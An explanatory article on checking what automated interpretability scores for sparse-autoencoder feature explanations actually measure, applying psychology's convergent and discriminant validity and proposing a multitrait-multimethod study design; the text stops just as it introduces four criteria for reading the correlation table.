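# Convergent and Discriminant Validity Checks for Interpretability Metrics

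## Background: scoring explanations and validating a measurement

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In much of this work on large language models, researchers split the model's internal activity into many small parts, have another language model write a short description of each part, and score how good each description is. Different kinds of score can rate the same description differently. Psychologists had a similar problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and in the 1950s they developed two checks for it. Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of measuring the same property give similar results. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different properties give different results, even when they share a method.

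### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Looking for a neuron's meaning in the texts that make its number large often fails, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they become active in unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual suspected cause, superposition. A layer with a few thousand dimensions can hold far more than a few thousand concepts if each concept is a direction in the space of activations (a particular mixture of many neurons) and the directions can overlap a little. Such a direction is called a feature.

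A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the list of activations x and computes a value fᵢ(x), zero or positive, for each of n features. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction dᵢ per feature and adds the directions up into an approximation of the original list:

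x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here b is a constant that the SAE learns along with the directions. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty that grows with the feature values. The penalty makes nearly all the fᵢ zero for any one token. Some newer SAEs, including Google's in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), are trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their size.

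One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations fall on references to the bridge, and weaker ones fall on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Most features are less clear-cut, and training does not guarantee that a learned direction will match a concept a person would recognise. For that reason, McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for concepts the model may represent. Templeton and colleagues call the learned units "features", as is common in work on scoring.

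Large SAEs have too many features for people to describe by hand. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any given token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million to describe. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century. Researchers also keep releasing more SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to a million features in a single SAE, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for several of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

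### The explain-then-score pipeline

The way around this is to have language models both write and check the explanations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, before SAEs came into wide use. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron of the much smaller model GPT-2 was active, and asked for a short explanation of the pattern. GPT-4 then received the explanation without the activations and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations, with 1 being a perfect match. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

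Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs, and their version shows the steps clearly:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, a set of passages that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer replies with an explanation, a short text such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence."
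3. Give the explanation to a second language model, the scorer, together with passages that the explainer has not necessarily seen, and test how well the scorer can use it.

The second step costs about $200 for a million features. The third can take several forms. For a simulation score, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token, as in the work on GPT-2. For a detection score, it only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. For a fuzzing score, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. For an intervention score, researchers instead alter the feature while the model is generating text and check whether the explanation fits the change in the output.

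Simulation, detection and fuzzing are input-side scores because they concern what activates a feature, while an intervention score is output-side because it concerns what the feature causes. OpenAI noted in 2023 that its method covered only the input side, and gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" would score high in both cases without explaining the neuron's function. Templeton and colleagues made the same distinction when they set out to show that their interpretations were right. Their first claim was that the bridge is present in the text whenever the bridge feature is active, and their second was that changing the feature changes what the model writes in a relevant way.

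Researchers use the scores for more than checking single explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the main instrument for judging how interpretable SAE features are, and notes that researchers also use them to decide which SAE designs are better. Because researchers rely on the scores so heavily, they have reason to check what the scores measure.

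### Constructs, reliability and validity

Suppose a researcher wants to know how anxious and how sociable 200 students are. Each student fills in two questionnaires, one on anxiety and one on sociability. Two observers also watch every student at a social event, and each rates both traits. After averaging the observers' ratings, the researcher has four scores per student: anxiety by questionnaire, anxiety by observation, sociability by questionnaire and sociability by observation.

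Anxiety here is a construct, a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things like answers and fidgeting. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." The paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 to decide what a test's publisher should investigate first. The committee found a gap in the existing ideas of validity. An employer who wants to predict job performance can correlate test scores with later performance, which is an accepted criterion, and needs no theory of what the test measures. Anxiety has no such criterion, because neither the observers' ratings nor the questionnaire answers can be taken as the truth about a student's anxiety.

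Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is also about anxiety. A test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Using the test to predict sweating needs no further justification. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible. For example, it might pick out students with high academic ambitions, who would naturally mind failing. The researcher then needs evidence that distinguishes the two interpretations. In the example, the test also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to maintain. Construct validity is the support that such a pattern of results gives to an interpretation of a score, and it comes in degrees.

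Human ratings of explanations are useful evidence in interpretability, but they don't make psychology's indirect method of validation unnecessary, because a measure can end up better than the judgement that first recommended it. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the thermometer. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Later it proved more consistent than touch and fitted better with physical theory, so touch stopped being the standard. No single comparison will show when a measure has become better than the original judgement.

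Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when only arbitrary details of the measurement change. The anxiety questionnaire is reliable if students get about the same score a week later, and the ratings are reliable if the two observers roughly agree. Reliability does not guarantee validity, because the observers could agree perfectly while both rating how quietly a student talks instead of how anxious the student is.

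Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Comparing two observers' ratings of students' anxiety at the same party is near the reliability end. Comparing a questionnaire with an observer's ratings is nearer the validity end, so if students who report a lot of anxiety also look anxious to observers, the agreement is convergent validity.

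Campbell and Fiske's larger contribution was to insist that agreement is only half of the evidence. A test can also be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of other things. If the anxiety and sociability questionnaires put the students in almost the same order, or almost exactly the reverse order, the researcher has probably not measured two traits, even if the questionnaires have different titles. Discriminant validity requires scores that can identify an anxious student who loves company, though the two sets of scores may still be correlated, since anxious people may really go out less.

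The usual reason for too much agreement is method variance, the differences in scores that come from the measuring procedure rather than the trait. Some students tick "agree" for almost any statement, which raises their scores on both questionnaires. An observer who likes a student may rate that student as both calm and sociable, which psychologists call the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cited ratings of teachers from 1920 in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, too high to be believable as a relationship between the traits themselves. They also cited a 1934 data set in which schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word test's measure of courtesy, so the scores depended mostly on the method of measurement.

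Campbell and Fiske concluded that every score reflects a "trait-method unit", which combines the trait (the property a researcher wants to measure) with the method (the procedure for measuring it). To separate the effects of trait and method, they proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the tables they compiled from published studies, variance due to the method usually exceeded variance due to the trait.

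### One property or several?

In interpretability, a feature and its explanation correspond to the student, and simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention correspond to the questionnaires and observers. The construct is harder to name, because calling it "how good the explanation is", as many people would, assumes that there is one such property.

Some of the results count against that assumption. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that is active on words such as "is" in "This is needed because". The explainer described these words as verbs that "link a subject to additional information", often in formal or descriptive writing. This explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, below the 0.5 or so that a random explanation would get. In fuzzing, the verb was already marked, so the scorer could recognize it as a linking verb. In detection, the scorer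 had to predict which unmarked sentences activate the feature, and the explanation helped little because most English sentences contain a verb of this kind. A second feature, which responds to web addresses containing a query, had an explanation that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A marked web address is easy to distinguish from other marked text, but predicting which part of the address activates the feature is much harder.

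When an explanation does well on one metric and badly on another, one of the metrics may be wrong, or they may measure different things. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of one construct fail to agree as expected, the disagreement alone cannot show whether the problem is the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct. Campbell and Fiske listed similar possibilities for cases where two methods give different results for a trait: neither method may be adequate, one may be measuring some other trait, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last possibility seems plausible for the linking-verb feature, because its explanation is right about the kind of token but nearly useless about the context, and a person could reasonably want to know both. But one feature is weak evidence, and noise could also produce such gaps. For this reason, van der Ben and colleagues, who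 study only the reliability of the scores, call reliability a precondition for any claim about validity.

A high correlation between two metrics is as ambiguous as a low one. Suppose the two questionnaires correlate at 0.7. Anxiety and sociability may be closely related, or students who like to tick "agree" may have done so on both. Interpretability scores are vulnerable to this problem because their methods overlap so much. When Paulo and colleagues compared simulation, fuzzing and detection, they used the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the scorer for all three. If that model knew little about chemistry, it would tend to give explanations of chemistry features low marks on every metric, however accurate they were, and the metrics would correlate partly for that reason. Fuzzing and simulation also both depend on picking the right tokens, so a strong correlation between them could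 reflect this shared task as easily as the general quality of the explanations.

More data on the same pair of metrics would make the correlation more precise but no less ambiguous. The researcher with the students can reduce the ambiguity only because there are four scores to compare. The researcher can check whether the questionnaire's anxiety scores agree with the observers' anxiety scores and whether they differ from the questionnaire's sociability scores. The equivalent for interpretability metrics is to score the same features on at least two properties that ought to differ, such as what activates a feature and what the feature causes, and to measure each property in at least two ways.

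## How simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention scores are computed

Every input-side score compares a feature's real activations on some test texts with the activations a reader of the explanation would expect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 published evaluation methods into this form. The methods differ in the formula used for the comparison, who or what supplies the expected values, whether each value is for a token or a whole text, and which texts are used. Researchers often use the same name for scores that differ in these ways.

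### Simulation

For a simulation score, the scorer's prompt contains the explanation and a passage in which each token has a blank beside it for the predicted activation, a whole number from 0 to 10. The standard procedure doesn't simply take the scorer's most likely answer. It uses the probability pₜ(k) that the scorer gives to each number k at token t, and takes the average:

sₜ = 0·pₜ(0) + 1·pₜ(1) + … + 10·pₜ(10)

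If the scorer gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the simulated activation is 7.4. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations s and the true activations a over all the test tokens:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the two lists. The score is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for useless predictions, and negative if the predictions tend to be high where the feature is low. Correlation doesn't depend on units, which helps because true activations have no natural scale from 0 to 10.

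In an invented example, a feature responds to bridges, and the passage is "The old bridge crosses the river near town", with one token per word. The true activations are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Given the explanation "references to bridges", a scorer predicts 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, making a small mistake on "river". The means are 0.75 and 1.25, the numerator is 40.5 and the denominator is 41.8, so the correlation is r = 0.97.

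Suppose instead that the explanation is "verbs for crossing something", and the scorer predicts the 8 on "crosses" rather than "bridge". The denominator stays the same, but the numerator falls to −7.5, so r = −0.18. An error of one token has lowered the score from nearly perfect to below chance. A detection score would not change, because the scorer only classifies whether the passage activates the feature, and it would correctly answer yes with either explanation.

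If a feature isn't active on any test token, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. This would happen often with random text, since most SAE features are rarely active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives the usual remedy, top-and-random sampling. The test uses five 64-token fragments on which the feature is strongly active and five random ones on which its activation varies at least a little. Purely random fragments would be better in a large sample, but 640 tokens are too few to include strong activations of any but the most common features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows the same protocol and skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments, so the rarest features get no score.

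Other versions of the simulation score use different texts:

- *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) sets OpenAI's version beside Anthropic's, which uses excerpts of only 8 tokens: 10 with top activations, 5 random, 22 spread evenly over the activation range, and 10 top ones out of context. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Anthropic also uses Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders instead of the values themselves.
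- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses four top and four random contexts.
- In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the scorer predicts activations on the same sequences that the explainer saw. An explanation can then score well by fitting those sequences and no others, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues want separate texts for explaining and scoring.

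The unit of prediction can also change. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for each token, but in their printed prompt they ask the scorer for one number per text. Scores from that prompt would be closer to a graded form of detection, and choosing the wrong word in the bridge example would no longer lower the score.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier of whether an SAE feature is active. A feature's activation is zero on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. A predictor that output the feature's average active value whenever it classified the feature as active, and zero otherwise, would capture most of that variation.

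In their detection test, the scorer reads the explanation and five passages in random order, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. They repeat this until the scorer has judged 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that do not. The score is the accuracy:

accuracy = (activating passages accepted + non-activating passages rejected) / all passages

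The research group EleutherAI had published a first version of that work in July 2024, with 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per feature. A scorer that always answered yes would have an accuracy of 50/70, or 0.71, without using the explanation. The group therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of non-activating passages rejected, which gives such a scorer 0.5.

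Van der Ben and colleagues define the detection score as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with a tie counting as half. Their prompt allows only ratings of 0 and 1, so the AUC equals the balanced accuracy. If there are also equal numbers of both kinds of passage, it equals plain accuracy.

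The choice of passages makes a larger difference. Van der Ben and colleagues use the ten passages with the highest activations and ten random ones, while Paulo and colleagues cover the whole activation range. One feature in the Paulo study responds to buffers of various kinds, but also to "buffs" and the television character Buffy. An explanation based on the top passages mentioned only buffers and had a detection score of 0.74 over the whole range, while a broader one that included Buffy scored 0.93. A test on top passages alone could easily fail to show this difference. *DLM-Scope* (2026) mixes top windows of text, a weighted selection of less active ones and random ones, and reports the judge's accuracy on these as the auto-interpretability score.

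Fuzzing uses the same arithmetic, but the scorer accepts a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation. In the bridge example, a scorer with the explanation "verbs for crossing something" would reject the passage when "bridge" is correctly marked, so fuzzing would reveal the mistake that detection missed. Researchers often call fuzzing a token-level score, but the scorer gives one answer per passage and never has to find the active token.

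Studies also differ in how they construct the wrongly marked passages for fuzzing. EleutherAI's first version took 70 activating passages per feature, marked 50 correctly, and in the other 20 marked random tokens where the feature was inactive. Paulo and colleagues list 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for fuzzing, as for detection. If the wrong marks are in passages on other subjects, the scorer can reject many of them from the context alone. Van der Ben and colleagues describe fuzzing in one place as judging marked tokens and in another as judging masked tokens, which the scorer cannot see, but the prompt they print uses marks.

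### What the scores cost

Cost was one of the main reasons for replacing simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
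| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation puts a whole passage in one prompt and reads the scorer's probabilities at every blank. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal those probabilities. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* therefore used GPT-4 to write the explanations but the older GPT-3.5 to simulate. Without the probabilities, a researcher has to simulate one token at a time, which costs about 30 times as much as detection.

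The cost gap may be larger in practice, because simulation is harder and benefits more from a strong scorer. Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama for the same explanations, while the two models' detection and fuzzing scores were similar. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing detection by Llama with simulation by Claude, which costs more than 50 times as much. The ratios are more useful than the dollar figures, which reflect prices at the time.

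### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also proposed two input-side scores that do not prompt a model for a judgment. Each gives every passage a number, then uses the AUC to check whether activating passages get higher numbers than non-activating ones. Both scores appear in their published table of correlations.

For the surprisal score, the number is the amount by which the explanation z makes the passage x more predictable:

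v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

The probabilities come from a base model, a language model that has not been trained to follow instructions. z₀ is the fixed filler description "Various unrelated sentences." The explanation "banking and financial institutions" should make a passage about a bank's branches easier to predict, but not a passage about football.

For the embedding score, a small model turns the explanation and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The passage's number is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the explanation's. This works like a search engine with the explanation as the query. It costs only about $50 for 100,000 features. The method suits explanations that describe a topic better than explanations of grammar, since a sentence that contains "plus" is not similar in meaning to a description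 of conjunctions.

### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) proposed four measures, three of them on the input side. In a detection test, the feature's activations supply the right answers and the scorer tries to match them. In *FADE*, a language model instead decides which texts contain the concept in the explanation, and the feature's activation serves as the classifier.

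Clarity asks whether the explanation is precise enough for someone to write texts that activate the feature. A language model writes passages from the explanation, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural text. Their formula is the absolute Gini coefficient:

G = | 2 × (share of pairs in which the concept text has the higher activation) − 1 |

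Each pair consists of one concept text and one other text. Apart from ties, the share in brackets is an AUC, so a clarity of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.75, and chance is 0 instead of 0.5. Because of the absolute value, a neuron with unusually low activations on concept texts can also score well. The formula as printed gives no credit for ties, which matters for SAE features because most of their activations are exactly zero. A feature with zero activation on every text would get a perfect score of 1. Counting each tie as half avoids this.

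EleutherAI had earlier described generation scoring, a simpler metric similar to clarity. A model writes ten passages based on the explanation, and the score is the number that activate the feature.

Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity but only natural text. The researchers pick passages with the highest activations and others from lower down the range, and a language model rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. They discard the 1s before computing G, and their own check of the ratings supports this step. GPT-4o mini, their usual judge, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but on only 45% of those it rated 1.

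Purity uses the same rated passages to check whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. The formula is average precision:

AP = Σⱼ (recallⱼ − recallⱼ₋₁) × precisionⱼ

To compute purity, the researcher ranks the passages by activation and moves a cut-off down the list. At each cut-off, recall is the share of all concept passages that are above it, and precision is the share of the passages above it that contain the concept. Suppose there are three passages, which in order of activation are a concept passage, an unrelated one and another concept passage. Precision is 1 at the first concept passage and 2/3 at the second, so purity is their average, 0.83. A polysemantic feature has low purity if its explanation covers only one of its meanings, but it could have high purity if the explanation lists them all.

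The explanation of one SAE feature in the study scores poorly on clarity but well on responsiveness and purity. The feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but the explanation is only "belt". Clarity is low because a model that writes passages about belts will rarely use the expression. The explanation does well on the other two measures because, in natural text, the passages that activate the feature most do mention a belt of some kind.

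### Intervention scores

OpenAI's 2023 work already included an intervention score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as its gold standard. The researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

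The change in the model's output is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they preserve it no better than a constant would. OpenAI mostly used correlation instead because it took much less compute and seemed a reasonable proxy. The ablation score involves an intervention, but the explanation it tests describes only what activates the neuron.

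Paulo and colleagues wanted a score for explanations of effects. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. For features like this, they score the explanation by how much easier it is to guess from text that the altered model has written:

S = average over prompts of [ log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

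As before, z is the explanation, and the probabilities come from a scorer model, here the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take 30 passages that activate the feature, spread over its activation range, and cut each one off just after the first token on which the feature is active.
2. Let the model continue each passage normally for up to eight tokens.
3. Let it continue the passage again while adding to the feature's activation, from the last token of the prompt onwards.
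4. Show the scorer each continuation, followed by a sentence that says the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and read off the probability that the explanation comes next.
5. Subtract the log-probability for the normal text from that for the altered text, and average over the prompts.

If the explanation is "numbers" and the altered text raises the explanation's average log-probability from −6 to −4, the score S is 2, meaning the altered text makes the explanation about seven times as likely. The score is negative if the altered text makes the explanation less likely, and unlike accuracy, it has no fixed maximum.

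A strong enough intervention would make almost any feature look easy to explain, because the model would repeat the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only at a fixed strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities p and its altered ones q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

The sum is over all possible next tokens w, and it is zero if the intervention changes nothing. For each feature, the researchers search for an amount of added activation that brings the divergence to within 10% of a chosen target. A feature with a weak effect on the output therefore gets more added activation than one with a strong effect, and S measures how easy the effect is to describe rather than how large it is.

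Intervention scoring also uses a different procedure to generate explanations. The explainer sees ten activating passages, cut off in the same way as the scorer's, each with the next tokens that became more likely when the researchers altered the feature. It is asked to summarise what the feature promotes in the output, not what activates it. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing and intervention scores for a feature therefore apply to two different explanations, so any disagreement between them could come from the explanations as well as the metrics. A study comparing the metrics would have to apply both to the same explanation.

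Puri and colleagues call their output-side measure faithfulness. The model continues random natural texts while the researchers set the feature to several different levels. For a neuron, they multiply its activation by a range of factors, some of them negative. For an SAE feature, which is usually at zero, they multiply the highest activation they observed in natural text. A language model then judges whether each continuation contains the concept in the explanation:

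faithfulness = max( max(R) − R₀, 0 ) / (1 − R₀)

R lists the share of continuations that contain the concept at each factor, and R₀ is that share when the feature is set to zero. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 40% at the most effective factor, faithfulness is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.33. The score is 1 if the concept appears in every continuation for at least one factor.

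Faithfulness uses the best result at any strength, whereas Paulo and colleagues keep the strength fixed. The judge does not check that the continuations are grammatical or make sense, so a feature can score well by making the model repeat a word. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the measure is unsuitable for neurons that suppress a concept. Most concepts are already rare in random text, so there is little to suppress.

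*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a third design. To test whether a neuron represents years, the researcher gives it the value it had on a different input and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The score is the share of swaps that succeed. This test is stricter than faithfulness because the model has to behave as if it had read that other input, not just mention years more often.

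Paulo and colleagues' cost table omits intervention scores. Intervention scoring generates little text, at most 480 tokens per feature for 30 pairs of continuations, but the researcher also has to run the model repeatedly to find the right intervention strength for each feature. Input-side scores can reuse one set of stored activations for all features.

### How the scores differ

The table compares the scores in their most common forms.

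| Score | Unit judged | Choice of texts | Side | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Each token | Usually half top-activating, half random | Input | Yes, predicts activations |
| Detection | Whole passage | Activating (top only or full range) and non-activating | Input | Yes |
| Fuzzing | Marked tokens in a passage, taken together | Correctly and wrongly marked passages | Input | Yes |
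| Surprisal | Whole passage | Activating and non-activating | Input | No verdict, but uses a language model's probabilities |
| Embedding | Whole passage | Activating and non-activating | Input | No, uses a small embedding model |
| Clarity | Whole passage | Written from the explanation, and random natural text | Input | No, but a language model writes the passages |
| Responsiveness | Whole passage | Natural text from high and lower activation levels | Input | Yes |
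| Purity | Whole passage | Same as responsiveness | Input | Yes |
| Intervention, as defined by Paulo and colleagues | Continuation of up to eight tokens | Activating passages, cut at the first active token | Output | No verdict, but uses a language model's probabilities |
| Faithfulness | Continuation | Random natural text | Output | Yes |

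## Designing a multitrait-multimethod study of interpretability metrics

Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores differ in both trait (what the explanation has to be right about) and method (what the scorer has to do). The explanation has to be right about passages for detection, marked tokens for fuzzing, and the activation of every token for simulation. Because the scorer's task changes too, a correlation between two of these scores cannot separate the effect of changing the trait from the effect of changing the method.

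Suppose detection and simulation correlate at only 0.3. Predicting which passages activate a feature may be a different ability from predicting its activation on each token, or the scorer may be less accurate when it has to give numbers instead of yes-or-no judgments. Paulo and colleagues think fuzzing and simulation mostly test the same thing, which would make them two methods of measuring one trait. This may well be right, but testing it would require measuring a second trait with the same two methods, which the usual comparison doesn't do.

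Campbell and Fiske found mostly incomplete designs of this sort in the psychological literature, which measured either one trait by two methods or several traits by one method. They warned that an incomplete design can make a false theory look true. Suppose a theory predicts that trait A is related to trait B but not to trait C. If the researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behavior, the shared questionnaire method alone can produce the predicted pattern.

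### Crossing three traits with two methods

The remedy is to measure every trait by every method. For explanations of SAE features, three traits are natural candidates:

- **Passage:** which passages activate the feature.
- **Token:** which token activates it, within a passage that does.
- **Effect:** what the feature causes in the model's output.

There is already evidence that the effect differs from the other two. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes and revises separate explanations of a feature's input and output sides. The two explanations differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. Their example is a feature that activates on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely".

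The first method is a language model's judgement on natural text. The second is direct measurement on generated text. A language model writes test texts from the explanation, and researchers record the activations and probabilities of the model under study, without a judge. Crossing the traits with the methods gives six measures.

| Trait | Judgement on natural text | Direct measurement on generated text |
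|---|---|---|
| Passage | Detection score | Clarity: activation on texts written from the explanation, compared with other texts |
| Token | Fuzzing score, with right and wrong marks in the same kind of activating passage | Share of written texts in which activation peaks on the token the writer named |
| Effect | How often a judge can pick out the altered model's text from the explanation | How much amplifying the feature raises the probability of texts written from the explanation |

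Both passage measures already exist. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to clarity. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation. A single pass or fail carries little information for a correlation, so a graded score on more texts is preferable. Liu and colleagues also generate near misses, which are texts just outside the explanation's scope. If a feature responds to all cats and the explanation says "kittens", texts about kittens will activate the feature, but so will near misses about adult cats, which reveals that the explanation is too narrow. Random comparison texts would rarely reveal this.

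In fuzzing, the right and wrong marks should all be in passages that activate the feature, as in EleutherAI's first version of the test. Otherwise the score partly measures the passage trait.

The judged effect measure can use a procedure from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then do the same for two other features chosen at random. A judge receives the explanation and the three sets of texts and picks the set that matches the explanation. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The judge reads altered output rather than natural text, which is unavoidable when the trait is an effect on output. Using natural passages as the prompts keeps the measure as close as possible to the others in its column.

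The two remaining measures are the hardest to build. To measure the token trait directly, the writer has to predict which token the feature will be active on before anyone runs the model. The score should include only texts that activate the feature somewhere. Otherwise, an explanation that is wrong about passages would lose marks again under the token trait. But this leaves few usable texts for the worst explanations, so their token scores will be noisy or missing. Many explanations also say nothing about position, and a feature for a two-word name might be active on either word. A tool from Liu and colleagues could help. It inserts one vocabulary token at a time into a short template such as "The {token}" and records the activation, but it is less suitable for features that depend on a longer context.

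A direct measure of the effect can start from the changes in the model's next-token scores when researchers amplify a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues average these changes over 32 random prompts and use the most affected tokens to write explanations. Liu and colleagues use similar changes to score explanations, but a language model decides which of the tokens fit, so their measure still has a judge. One way to avoid this is to have the writer produce texts showing the predicted effect in advance, and to compute for each text x

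Δ(x) = log p(x | feature amplified) − log p(x | normal model)

The score would be the probability that a text written from the explanation has a higher Δ than a control text of the same length. The controls are needed because a strong intervention can make almost any normal text less likely.

In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim gives the need for a fully crossed design as one reason researchers have made little use of the approach since 1959. Some traits don't suit every method. Weight, for example, is hard to measure by an observer's impression. If the direct token measure proves unworkable, a researcher can drop the token trait and still have a crossed design with two traits and two methods, which would give six correlations instead of fifteen.

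The two methods are not fully independent, since one uses a language model as the judge and the other uses one as the writer. Any knowledge gap the two models share would lower scores in every cell. Campbell and Fiske wanted methods to be completely independent or, failing that, to vary as much as possible in their data sources and in how they classify the data. Here that means at least using writer and judge models from different developers.

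One method uses natural text and a judge, while the other uses generated text and no judge, so a low correlation between the two passage measures could come from either difference. This matters for explanations that are true of natural text but too vague to generate text from, such as "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt". Crossing the two differences would give four methods, but direct measurement on natural text is difficult because something has to decide whether a natural passage fits the explanation. The embedding and surprisal scores come closest to such a measurement.

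### Fifteen correlations and four criteria

Six measures have 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairwise correlations. Three are between measures that share only a trait, six are between measures that share only a method, and six are between measures that share neither.

| | Passage, judged | Token, judged | Effect, judged | Passage, direct | Token, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, judged | method | | | | |
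| Effect, judged | method | method | | | |
| Passage, direct | **trait** | neither | neither | | |
| Token, direct | neither | **trait** | neither | method | |
| Effect, direct | neither | neither | **trait** | method | method |

Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for reading such a table:

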